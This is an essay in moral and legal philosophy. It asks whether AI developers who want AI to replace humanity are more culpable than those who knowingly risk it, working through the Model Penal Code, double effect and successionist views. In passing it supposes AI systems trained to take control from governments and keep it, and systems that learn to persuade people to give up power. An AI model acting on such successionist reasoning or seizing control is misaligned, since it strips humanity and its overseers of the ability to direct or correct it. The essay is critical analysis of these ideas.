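# Intending versus Knowingly Risking the Replacement of Humanity by AI

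## The question and the grades of fault

Some of the people who work on advanced artificial intelligence hope it will one day replace humanity. Many more want other things from it, such as medical cures, profit or an advantage for their country, and keep building it even though they think it may kill or displace everyone. Criminal law and moral philosophy both offer ways to compare these people. Criminal codes commonly grade a harm by the state of mind behind it, so aiming at a death is treated as worse than risking one. The doctrine of double effect, which has roots in Catholic moral theology, sometimes allows people to cause a harm as a side effect, for a good enough reason, even though they may not aim at it. Applied to AI, these ideas raise the question of whether someone who wants AI to replace humanity is more culpable than someone who knowingly risks it.

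Both attitudes exist. A successionist holds that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is a much-cited example, though most of the evidence about his view comes from other people. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Page thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relays an account from the MIT professor Max Tegmark, who remembers Page arguing at a party in 2015 that digital life was a natural and desirable next step. Elon Musk's account is the harshest. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, covered Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff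 to his connections* quotes the key exchange, in which Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans and Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk was a litigant promoting his own account of why OpenAI exists, so his wording deserves some caution. Tegmark's account supports the general drift of Musk's, but not the remark about AI wiping out all humans.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward), told an audience in 2023 that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession", as Jacobin reports. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by it, is "inevitable" for four reasons: nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can steer it; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates;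 they will not stop at the human level; and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He encourages people to be proud of succession, but he also told Patel that change should be voluntary. Sutton predicts succession and publicly approves of it, which falls short of acting in order to bring it about. Landymore points out that he does not design models for the big technology firms.

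Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, saw something more dangerous in such statements. In an autumn 2023 interview, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, the journalist Garrison Lovely put Page's argument to him. Bengio said it gave him the creeps and added that Sutton had made the same argument. He described it as "playing dice with humanity's future" and thought it should be a crime, like human cloning. When Lovely asked what exactly the crime would be, Bengio said it would be working towards "AI systems that could overpower us and have their own self interest by design".

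That answer conflates two kinds of fault, aiming at a result ("by design") and risking it ("could overpower us"). People who play dice with something usually hope not to lose it, whereas a person who wants AI to succeed humanity has no such hope. Bengio can be charitably read as consistent, but only if the aim and the gamble have different objects. On that reading, the person aims at independent machines and gambles on what those machines then do to everyone else. This fits Bengio's statement in the same interview that he does not know whether the result would be extinction. But he does not specify whether the aim or the gamble would make the conduct criminal under his proposal.

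The distinction matters because Bengio judges the leading AI companies quite differently. Many of their people, he says, know the dangers and are also gambling, in their case that they can build machines that are both safe and very powerful. That bet "might be reasonable" if they take care. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed builder at one of the large laboratories who was more resigned. He expected superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently, called this "not my preferred outcome", and saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. He continues to build without intending the outcome he expects.

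### Killing, loss of control and dwindling

Replacement could come about in at least three ways, and a charge of intending or risking it means little until one knows which.

The plainest form of replacement is killing. Jacobin reports that in a 2015 talk, Sutton imagined that everything fails and AI kills everyone, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the last form of intelligent life. This case would have about eight billion victims in the ordinary sense, so it is easy to compare with homicide in law.

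People could also survive but lose control. Bengio separates this from extinction, writing that humanity "could lose control to an AI" which does not destroy it. Teslo describes a version that some in San Francisco regard as a good outcome, in which a benevolent AI keeps people in comfort and decides the direction of their civilisation for them. The border between this and ordinary delegation is contested. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) relates that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should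 stay subject to democratic processes. A useful test is whether people can take the decision back, with replacement beginning when nobody can. A hospital that lets software choose treatments is still delegating, because it can switch the software off.

Humanity could also dwindle without any killing, and perhaps without anyone seizing power at any one moment. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, expects something like this in a world run by posthumans, by which Torres means digital beings or radically transformed people. Biological humans would have no economic or political role, would use resources that their successors wanted, and would die out. Torres argues from incentives and doesn't give a detailed forecast or say how much force the extinction would involve.

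How seriously a person is at fault depends partly on which of these forms they intend or risk. Someone who hopes that humanity will shrink peacefully over several centuries, while everyone now alive lives out a full life, does not intend murder. The wrong, if there is one, is to humanity as a whole or to its future. Consent could also matter morally to a handover of control, though it could hardly matter in the same way to a massacre. A person can also intend one form while risking another, as when an AI developer wants AI to govern and accepts some chance that it will kill people.

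### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The clearest vocabulary for the states of mind comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and many American states have drawn on. Section 2.02 has four grades of fault. *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (Simons 2014) lists them in the usual order of decreasing culpability and gives the example of a cyclist who keeps riding fast on a path shared with pedestrians. The versions below extend that example to all four grades. In each, the cyclist hits a walker and breaks the walker's wrist, and only her state of mind and what she can see ahead of her change.

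She acts purposely if the injury is her "conscious object". For example, she might steer at the walker because she wants to hurt him, or because she wants his phone and means to get it by knocking him down. The likelihood of injury does not matter, so she acts purposely even if he would probably jump clear.

She acts knowingly if she is aware that the injury is "practically certain" to follow. For example, she is late for a train and walkers fill the path. She can see that nobody could get through at this speed without hitting someone, though she would be glad if they all moved aside.

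Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". For example, the path is busy but not full, and she realises that somebody may step out but keeps her speed because she dislikes braking. The Code also requires the disregard to be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in her situation, which excludes small everyday risks.

She is negligent if she is unaware of the danger but should be aware of it. For example, she may be reading a message on her phone and not have noticed the walkers. Again the lapse must be gross, but this time the standard is the care a reasonable person would take.

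If the walker had died, the grade of fault would largely determine the crime. Simons notes that the law typically treats both purposeful and knowing killing as murder, reckless killing often as involuntary manslaughter, and negligent killing as negligent homicide. So in homicide the most important distinction is usually between knowledge and recklessness. The distinction between purpose and knowledge, which is nearly the same as the one double effect draws, matters elsewhere, as in attempts, complicity and treason, where the prosecution must often prove purpose. In her opinion in *Borden v. United States*, Kagan (2021) likewise calls recklessness less culpable than purpose or knowledge, and concludes that a crime requiring only recklessness cannot count as a "violent felony" towards a fifteen-year minimum sentence. As The ALI Adviser summarises the reasoning, a reckless person shows too little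 concern about a risk of injury, which is different from deciding to injure.

Antill disputes this ranking in a note for the *Yale Law Journal*, arguing that if culpability depends on how well a person responds to reasons, people who act purposely will often be less culpable than people who do the same thing recklessly. For example, most people would think far worse of a man who plays Russian roulette with a stranger for amusement than of a son who ends his dying father's life at the father's request, though only the son intends to kill. The ranking is better read as a presumption that intending harm is worse than risking it when all else is equal, which is often not the case.

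The grades also don't predict how a court would treat an AI developer. *Artificial Guilt?*, the lawyers' guide in Just Security, calls this uncertain and cites Ford's trial for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pintos killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known of the flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

### Blame and permission

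The four grades measure culpability, which is how much blame a person deserves for an act. Permissibility is a separate question of whether anyone may do the act at all. Impermissible acts are often blameworthy, but not always. Suppose a ten-year-old rides at full speed down the crowded path because his older brother dared him to. Nobody may ride like that among walkers, and an adult who sees him coming is right to stop him. Yet few people would blame the boy much, given his age and the pressure on him. Similarly, a junior laboratory engineer whose managers have lied to her about test results may help do something that should never be done, and deserve little blame for it.

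Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, criticizes American criminal law for blurring this point. A code should set out for the public which risks are prohibited and, separately, for courts when someone who took such a risk deserves punishment. Laws modelled on the Code define reckless and negligent states of mind but don't specify which risks are prohibited.

Recklessness requires that the risk be "unjustifiable". A doctor cycling to a man in cardiac arrest may ride faster than a commuter, and if her reason is good enough she is not reckless, however clearly she sees the danger. So showing that a developer knew the odds is not enough to prove him reckless. One must also decide whether those odds were worth taking for what he hoped to gain, and whether he was entitled to take them on other people's behalf. The Code's definitions of purpose and knowledge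 have no such requirement, and it deals with justifications for those elsewhere.

### Six builders

Real developers have mixed motives and do not publish all of them, so the comparison is clearer with six imagined developers. Each runs a laboratory that trains increasingly capable AI systems, and all six do similar work with similar skill.

| Builder | What the builder wants | What the builder believes | Attitude to replacement |
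|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI in humanity's place | The project may achieve it | Aims at it |
| B | A successor, if a worthy one is possible | The AI may or may not prove worthy | Will hand over if it does, and otherwise not |
| C | Cures for diseases | Replacement is virtually certain if the project succeeds | Does not want it, and goes ahead |
| D | Cures for diseases | The risk of replacement is 10% | Dreads it |
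| E | Cures for diseases | The risk of replacement is 10% | Would not mind it |
| F | Cures for diseases | The risk is probably high | Avoids finding out |

None of them is far-fetched. B's position resembles that of the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who wants AI development to produce a "worthy successor" and made that the theme of a symposium in 2025. D's figure is not unusual in San Francisco, where, according to Teslo, many people put the probability of human extinction at 10% or more.

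A acts with purpose. C comes close to acting with knowledge, but is certain of replacement only if the project works, and it may not. D and E hold the same belief, so the Code counts both as reckless if the risk is unjustifiable. Simons considers this a weakness of the scheme, because every grade except purpose depends on what people believed or should have believed, and not on how much they cared. B and F fall under special rules. The Code generally treats a conditional purpose as purpose, and it can treat awareness that a fact is highly probable as knowledge of it. No builder is merely negligent, because a developer at the frontier could hardly claim never to have thought of the danger. Obsolete notes that in 2023 the heads of the top laboratories signed a public statement on the risk of extinction.

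The first question is who among the six deserves more blame, and by how much. Aiming at replacement is presumed to be worse than knowingly risking it, which suggests that A is most to blame, but the expected number of deaths can be a strong reason to blame others more. Suppose that replacement means killing everyone and that A's project has a one in a hundred chance of achieving it. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths. For D it is 800 million, and for C, if the project succeeds, it is nearly everyone.

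The other question is whether the difference between the builders ever changes what they may do. Double effect implies that it can, since it forbids intending the harm as well as requiring that the good be proportionate to it. If that is right, there could be a project that D may pursue and A may not, even though the risk to the same people is equal. If it is wrong, A's hopes matter to how we judge A but not to whether the project should go ahead. Defining the crime Bengio proposes would require an answer, because a law against building successors "by design" would stop A but not D, while a law against a 10% risk of replacement would stop both.

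## Aiming at replacement: the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect could distinguish A from D even if both carry equal risk. It grew out of the narrower question of whether a person may kill an attacker.

### From self-defence to four conditions

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas took up this problem in his *Summa Theologiae*, in the article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense* (English translation at CCEL). He wrote that one act can have two effects, even if the agent intends only one of them. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". His act is therefore lawful, provided he uses no more force than he needs. Aquinas added that a private person may not intend to kill even in self-defence, though soldiers and officers of the law may do so for the public good.

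Scholars disagree about whether this is the modern doctrine. Vicente Alonso argued in a 1937 dissertation that Aquinas forbade killing only as an end, which would let the defender choose the attacker's death as a means to his own safety. Mangan (1949) replies in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* that Aquinas lets soldiers and officers intend a death for the sake of the common good, so "intending" must include intending something as a means, and Aquinas forbids private persons to intend a death even in that way.

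Mangan's reply is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether the argument covers victims who have attacked nobody. According to Weiss (2017), Aquinas thought it unlawful to cause the foreseeable death of innocent people, whether or not anyone intended it. Humanity is not attacking AI developers, so if Weiss is right, D gets no support from Aquinas himself and must rely on later theologians who applied the principle to innocent victims.

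In its modern form the principle has four conditions, and an action with a good and a bad effect must meet all of them. Mangan's wording is in quotation marks:

1. The action must "in itself from its very object be good or at least indifferent". In the Catholic tradition, a man who lies under oath to save a friend fails here, whatever good the lie does.
2. The agent must have the right aim, "that the good effect and not the evil effect be intended".
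3. The harm must not be what brings about the benefit: "that the good effect be not produced by means of the evil effect".
4. There must be "a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect".

Traditional Catholic writers treat the ban on intending an innocent person's death as absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* also describes a secular version, in which a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing it as a means.

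Philosophers usually illustrate the conditions with two pilots. A terror bomber bombs a city so that the enemy government, fearing more slaughter, will surrender. A tactical bomber attacks a military facility and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Suppose both want to end the war and are certain to kill the same number of people. The terror bomber fails the second and third conditions because he relies on civilian deaths to bring about the surrender. The tactical bomber meets both because he relies on the destruction of the facility. Whether his attack is permissible then depends on the fourth condition, that is, on whether the facility is worth those lives and whether he could destroy it with less harm to civilians.

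Di Nucci argues in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that the example is underspecified. It doesn't explain why one pilot sets out to kill children if both have the same beliefs about what would win the war. People may condemn him because that choice is unwarranted, not because of double effect. A defender of the doctrine can answer by adding a detail, such as that the terror bomber has no military target within range. Still, the objection is a good reason to make the pilots, or the builders, alike in everything except what they intend.

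### Builders A and D under the four conditions

Suppose A's project and D's each carry a 10% risk of replacement, where replacement means everyone's death. A hopes for it and D dreads it.

Both meet the first condition if their act is training AI systems, which is not wrong in itself. Only D meets the second, since D wants cures and does not want anyone to die.

D also meets the third condition, because the cures would come from the AI's research and people's deaths would contribute nothing to them. Whether A meets it depends on what good A hopes for. If A wants a world of artificial minds without people in it, replacement is A's end, not a means to some further good, so the second condition rules out A's action. If A wants something else, such as the fastest possible growth of intelligence, and thinks it can't happen until people are gone, A fails the third condition too.

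The fourth condition remains, and D may well fail it. Philosophers dispute whether any good could be proportionate to a risk of extinction. Even if one could, D would have to look for safer ways of getting it. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of the conditions, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that anyone who could attain the good effect without the bad one should do so. If a narrower system trained only on biology would find most of the same cures with much less risk, D may not choose the general one, however much D dreads the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the idea that a harm becomes permissible merely because nobody intended it as a common misreading.

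Unlike the two pilots, who want the same thing and differ over the means, A and D want different things, so we may judge them differently partly because D's goal is better. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, notes that hardly anyone disputes that it is wrong to cause harm as an end in itself, except perhaps to people who deserve it. The doctrine is controversial because of what it implies about harm caused as a means. A closer match for D would be a builder who wants the same cures but expects governments to switch his system off before it finds them, and so trains it to take control from them and keep it.

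### The test of failure

A common way to find out what people intend is to imagine that the harm doesn't happen and see whether their plan still works. For AI developers, this means imagining that humanity survives and keeps control while everything else goes as the developer hoped. If D's system works, the cures arrive and people still run the world, D has everything D wanted. A's plan has failed in that same world, because the AI serves the species it was meant to replace. It would be a mistake to imagine instead that the AI was never built, because both developers would then be disappointed, even though D would be disappointed only by the lack of cures.

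Replacement is an end for A and a side effect for D, but it is a means for the builder who trains his system to take control from governments. People are an obstacle to him. He gains nothing from their loss of control in itself, and would be content if they had never threatened his project. But taking control from them is a step in his plan, and that step fails if they keep it, even if the governments later decide to leave the system running and he gets his cures anyway. The test therefore has to cover each step of the plan as well as its final result.

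How a builder responds when the project goes off course is also evidence of what the builder intends. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe a man called Bill who wants Sam dead. Bill expects a drunk driver to kill Sam, but drives to the scene to do it himself if the driver misses. His readiness to adjust his behaviour to make sure Sam dies shows that he aims at the death. Similarly, if A's system turned out to be one that readily obeyed people, A would retrain it, while D would be relieved. Unlike a builder's hopes, this evidence can be inspected, because a laboratory keeps records of why it retrained a model.

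But the test gives an awkward result in the case philosophers most often use to explain the doctrine. McMahan relates the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's argument that even the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead for long enough to frighten their government. If they hid in deep shelters and came out after the surrender, his plan would have worked perfectly. So by the test of failure, he does not intend to kill them.

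### "I intend AI to rule, not that people die"

Some harms are so close to what a person is aiming at that it seems absurd to call them side effects. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In Philippa Foot's example, which Fischer and colleagues reprint, a fat man is stuck in the exit of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him by rising water could use a stick of dynamite to get out. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces," but she admitted that defenders of the doctrine would have trouble saying where to draw the line.

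A successionist could similarly say, "I intend AI to rule, not people to die." This is a better excuse than the explorers', because nobody survives being blown to pieces, whereas people could live under a benevolent AI, as some in San Francisco hope to. Whether the excuse succeeds depends on how finely one may divide an intention.

The Catholic thinkers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez distinguish very finely between what people intend and what they only foresee. On the narrow view that McMahan discusses, people intend only what their plan strictly requires. Suppose someone's only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower. McMahan finds it plausible that she could fire it intending only to stop him, although she knows the flames will kill him. By the same reasoning, a successionist whose plan would work with people alive does not intend their deaths, even if he is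 sure they will follow. But even on the narrow view, he intends replacement in the serious sense of humanity losing control, because he wants AI to have the final say over humanity's future permanently, and people cannot keep that say if AI has it.

McMahan objects that the narrow view would make the doctrine permit almost anything, because hardly anyone strictly needs another person to be dead. *What have I done?* makes the same objection with more extreme examples. A nuclear bomber could say he intends only to end a war by pressing a button, and a concentration camp guard could say he intends only to keep his job by mixing one chemical with another. The essay argues that intentions are public, and that our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing something determines how to describe them. It draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote that circumstances "dictate what descriptions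 of your intention you must admit". Finnis accepts some such limit. He says that if a blackmailer will spare his hostages only if a certain man is killed, anyone who meets that demand cannot deny choosing to kill.

This would cover a builder who arms his system and instructs it to crush resistance. He has chosen to kill, whatever he believes about the future of intelligence. It helps less with a builder who only trains a very capable system and expects it to prevail over humans. Nobody has done that before, so people have no settled understanding of what counts as doing it. Their judgements may also be biased, since the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

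Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the problem by not asking whether the agent intended the harm itself. He distinguishes two ways of harming people. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to serve his purpose, and that involvement harms them. In indirect agency, either he does not involve them for a purpose or the involvement he intends is not what harms them. The terror bomber certainly intends his bombs to hit the civilians, and that is enough to make his agency direct, whether or not he needs them dead. Quinn holds that direct harm requires a stronger justification than equal indirect harm, though it is not always wrong. On this view, a successionist who wants AI to govern people needs that stronger justification if they die from being governed, because he intended them to have that role.

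McMahan thinks that Quinn is close to the truth but catches the wrong cases. A court that summons someone for jury duty deliberately involves her in its plans and restricts her liberty, which looks like harmful direct agency. To exclude such cases Quinn requires that the act violate a right of the victim, but McMahan shows that this lets other people off too easily. His own version looks at the effects on people that the agent strictly intends. An act is potentially harmful direct agency if one of those effects meets any of these descriptions:

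- it is itself bad for the person;
- the agent believes that it is bad for the person under some other description;
- the agent believes that, in the circumstances, it is enough to cause the person significant harm or a high probability of it.

The first or second description covers the successionist who wants only AI rule, if losing control of the future is bad for people. Whether the deaths also make his act direct depends on what he believes. If he expects an AI government to kill its subjects, the third description applies, even if he wanted only the government. If he has good grounds for expecting it to keep people safe, he can fairly answer the charge of aiming at their deaths by saying that he wanted only the government. McMahan's version is the most useful of the three here because, under it, the successionist is responsible for what he thinks his successor will do. Its weakness is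 that McMahan gives no figure for "high probability". A one-in-a-million chance is too low, but he doesn't say whether 10% would be enough.

McMahan also allows that some facts, which he calls nullifiers, cancel the objection to direct agency. The juror's duty to serve is one, which is why the court may summon the juror. The victim's consent or guilt can also cancel the objection. If people freely agreed to hand control to AI, their consent would remove the special objection to intending it, at least as far as they themselves were concerned. A successionist who acts without asking them cannot appeal to their consent.

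### Using people and removing them

Quinn treats direct harm more severely because it involves the offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes. This reason fits the terror bomber, who kills civilians to send a message to their government. It seems to fit the successionist less well, because he may have no use for people at all.

Writers who follow Quinn therefore divide direct harm into two kinds. Opportunistic agency takes advantage of the victims, so the agent would be worse off if they had not been there. In eliminative agency, the agent removes the victims as an obstacle and would have managed just as well without them. Walen (2017), in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Noncombatants*, reports the standard view that eliminative killing is easier to justify than opportunistic killing.

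A successionist mostly seeks to remove people rather than use them. An empty planet with the same computers on it would serve his purpose as well as an inhabited one. Even if he wants AI to inherit human culture, he needs nothing more from people once they have passed it on. One exception would be a builder who used people to help disempower them, by releasing a system to the public so that it could learn from millions of conversations how to persuade people to give up power.

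Still, "I only wanted people out of the way" seems a poor defence for a successionist. Eliminative killing, which removes someone as a threat or obstacle, is thought less bad than killing someone to make use of him, and much of the reason is that we associate it with self-defence. *On Killing Threats as a Means (2015)* discusses Jonathan Quong's proposal that someone who kills an innocent person threatening her life merely eliminates a threat, whereas someone who kills a bystander to save herself uses him as a survival tool. The paper argues that this contrast cannot by itself explain why killing the threat is permissible. The contrast is even less able to justify killing people who threaten nobody. A burglar who shoots a householder for standing between him and the safe has also removed an obstacle, but few people would think better of him for that. Humanity "obstructs" the successionist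 by keeping control of its own future, and he had no right to that control.

D neither uses people nor removes them, but an example from Fischer and colleagues suggests that this may count for little in D's favor. A bomb is beside some valuable books in a library, and Mary is working at the far end of the room. To save the books, someone carries the bomb to her table and runs. His plan doesn't require her death or even her presence, so on Quinn's account he harms her only indirectly. In another version, he tricks her into carrying the bomb away herself, which is direct agency. Fischer and colleagues find the two acts equally hard to justify, and think the first act is so objectionable partly because Mary's death is pointless.

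D also endangers people who have no part in the plan. D can reply that cures are worth more than books and that many of the people at risk would benefit from the cures. But those reasons fall under the fourth condition, and they don't show that D respects the people at risk more than a builder who uses them does.

### Risks rather than certainties

In the standard cases, the harm is certain or nearly certain. Mangan's principle covers an action that a person "foresees will produce" both a good and a bad effect, and the tactical bomber knows that civilians will die. D's case differs because D believes that replacement probably will not happen.

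Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, defines a double-effect act as one that involves more than "a general awareness of a risk" of the bad effect, which would seem to exclude D. Cavanaugh (1995), in *Aquinas and the Historical Roots of Proportionalism*, reads Aquinas in nearly the opposite way. A hard blow in self-defence may kill the attacker, wound him or drive him off. His death is one of several normal results, neither inevitable nor a fluke, so on this reading Aquinas permits the defender to risk the attacker's life. *Aquinas's Account of Double Effect* also concludes that Aquinas's argument does not extend to inevitable harms, since nobody can "risk" the inevitable. In this respect D is closer to Aquinas's own case than the tactical bomber is, though Weiss's point about innocent victims still counts against D. Simons says in a footnote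 that it is not entirely clear whether the doctrine contrasts purpose with knowledge or with mere recklessness.

One argument for including risks is that if a good enough reason can justify a harm that is sure to happen, a weaker reason should be able to justify a small chance of the same harm. Probability then belongs under the fourth condition. Cataldo seems to accept this, since the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that he counts the degree of certainty of the bad effect among the things to weigh there. On this approach, D's project, with its 10% risk of replacement, is easier to justify than one certain to cause replacement and harder to justify than one with a 1% risk.

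Long odds excuse an intended harm much less than an unintended one. McMahan imagines someone who asks his wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle, and it does. In one version, the nephew ignored the risk as negligible. In the other, he stands to inherit and sent his uncle out hoping that lightning would strike him. The odds and the causal chain are the same in both versions. McMahan sees a special objection only to the second nephew, though he does not go so far as to call him a murderer.

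A is in the second nephew's position, and cannot answer the objection by pointing out that the project will probably fail. Suppose, as before, that A has a 1% chance of bringing about everyone's death, while D runs a 10% risk of it. An absolute ban on intending death would, strangely, forbid A's project but allow D's to be weighed against its benefits, although D's is ten times as dangerous. McMahan and Quinn can avoid this result, because for them intention only raises the justification that a harm requires, and a large enough difference in risk could outweigh it. But neither says how much extra risk would cancel out a bad intention, so their versions rank the two builders clearly only when the risks are similar.

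A person can also intend a risk without intending the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that a surgeon does this when she performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient, because she chooses the operation for its lower risk of death. D probably does not intend a risk in this sense, since a perfectly safe way of training the system would suit D better. A clearer case would be a developer who began a dangerous training run to frighten governments into a treaty. He would hope that nothing went wrong, but he would need the danger to be real, or at least to look real. McMahan counts exposure to a risk as itself bad for a person, so his version of the doctrine would treat this developer as harming people directly if the developer meant the danger to be real.

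Aquinas discusses accidental killing in the article after the one on self-defence in the CCEL text. He says that a man who causes a death while pursuing a lawful occupation is not guilty of it if he took due care, but that without due care he does not escape guilt for murder. Looking for cures is a lawful occupation, so under this rule D's defence would depend on the precautions D took, such as testing the system, limiting what it could reach and being ready to stop. Dreading replacement would not be a substitute for these precautions.

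## Intending to hand over only if the AI proves worthy

Builder B, like A, wants AI to replace humanity, but B adds the condition that the AI must deserve to. Daniel Faggella calls such an AI a "worthy successor". He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. B's condition may make B's intention different in kind from A's, or it may only make B more selective.

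### What would count as worthy

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The article, which argues against successionism, could quote only the keynote speakers by name, so readers cannot check most of the remarks it attributes to other guests.

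Faggella's own case starts from consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, which he thinks may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries it now but might not be its best carrier. He asked why people should not let AI take over if it could spread consciousness much further and have experiences and kinds of value that people cannot imagine. On this account, a worthy successor must at least be conscious, so a system that outcompeted people but felt nothing would not qualify. A future with the successor in charge must also contain more value than a human one.

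That leaves a lot open, including how anyone would find out whether a machine is conscious. In *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, Faggella presents his podcast as a place to ask how people should "define and create" a worthy successor, and his guests have their own answers. At the symposium, Vox found some people who wanted humans to merge with AI and others who wanted descendants that leave humanity behind. One biologist would let AI work out how to merge the two and then control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from a large AI company did not require that humans survive, which differs from B's attitude. People agree so little about what counts as worthy that outsiders can learn almost nothing from the word about what a particular builder would accept.

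### Plans with an "if" in them

A conditional intention is a settled intention to do something if a stated condition holds. Klass (2009), in *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, gives the example of Jones, who owns a coffee shop and intends to buy the building next door only if she gets a construction loan. She hasn't changed her mind if she doesn't buy because the loan falls through, but she has if she backs out because a Starbucks is opening across the street. B's condition, that the AI proves worthy, works like the loan. If the AI proves unworthy and stays under human control, B will be disappointed but will have followed the plan.

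Klass builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that intentions are plans, which organise how a person thinks and acts until they are carried out. Someone who intends a result must eventually settle on the means to it, and must not adopt plans that conflict with it. By contrast, a person can hope that a worthy AI will take over one day and do nothing about it, or predict succession, as Sutton does, without working towards it. An undecided builder plans to think about handing over once he sees what he has built, whereas B has already done that thinking and only has to find out whether the AI is worthy. Child (2017), in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, likewise treats serious consideration of alternatives as a sign that a person has not yet decided, and so does not yet intend.

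Klass's analysis shows that "only if" is ambiguous here. Taken strictly, "I will hand over only if the AI is worthy" rules out handing over to an unworthy AI, but it doesn't commit the speaker to handing over to a worthy one. It is a safeguard that even someone who opposes replacement could state. B goes further and intends to hand over if the AI is worthy and not otherwise. A developer who talks about worthy successors could mean either, so it is worth asking which.

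Klass also distinguishes conditions that a planner treats as open questions from conditions that she takes for granted. Jones doesn't know whether she will get the loan, so she plans for both outcomes. She also knows that buildings sometimes burn down, but when deciding whether to expand she assumes that this one won't. The distinction suggests a way to test B's sincerity. If B really regards the AI's worth as an open question, B will prepare for the AI to prove unworthy. B's laboratory will have tests that the AI could fail, people with the authority to stop the project, and a way to contain a system that B rejects. If B prepares only for the handover, B has assumed that the AI will prove worthy and is hard to distinguish from A in practice.

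These distinctions matter in criminal law because, as Yaffe (2004) points out in *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea*, the exact intention behind an act can make a difference of years in prison, or even of life and death. Yaffe applies Bratman's theory to criminal intent and, according to Klass, argues that the distinction between open and assumed conditions doesn't settle who is criminally liable. If so, B can't escape blame merely by keeping the question of worthiness open, because blame also depends on what kind of condition worthiness is.

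Child goes further and argues that intentions about one's own future conduct are always conditional. Some have an explicit condition, as when a woman intends to rob a shop only if she cannot pay her rent. Others have an implicit one, because even a determined robber would turn back if she found police surrounding the shop. By this reasoning, A's intention is conditional too. A has never thought of calling the project off, but presumably would if the only AI available were a machine that shut itself down as soon as people were gone. B's intention therefore does not differ from A's merely by being conditional.

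### The carjacker who hoped not to shoot

American federal law makes it a crime to take a car by force or intimidation "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". A man named Holloway and his armed accomplice picked out cars they wanted, followed them until they parked, and demanded the keys at gunpoint. The accomplice testified that they planned not to hurt anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". Holloway punched one driver who hesitated, but there was no other violence.

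In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Holloway's conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the robber's intent is judged at the moment he demands the car. If he has decided to shoot the driver for refusing, he already has the forbidden intent, even if the driver complies, but he does not have it if he is only bluffing. Stevens relied partly on a 1912 Illinois case in which a union organiser pointed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and quit work. From such cases he drew the principle that a defendant cannot cancel a forbidden intent by demanding that the victim meet a condition the defendant "has no right to impose". The ruling interprets a single statute, and Stevens acknowledged that courts in North Carolina and Ohio had reached the opposite conclusion about conditional intent.

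Justice Scalia dissented because he thought this was not what "intent" means. If a friend is seriously ill, nobody says "I intend to go to his funeral next week", because the plan depends on something the speaker hopes will not happen. The carjacker likewise hoped that nobody would resist, so for Scalia his intent to kill if resisted was not an intent to kill. Scalia warned that the majority's reading, applied to other crimes, would cover a man who bought cocaine for his own use and told his wife that he could resell it in an emergency. He also thought that juries would struggle to decide what a defendant had planned to do in a situation that never arose. Justice Thomas, who dissented separately, found no settled tradition of counting conditional intent that Congress could have had in mind.

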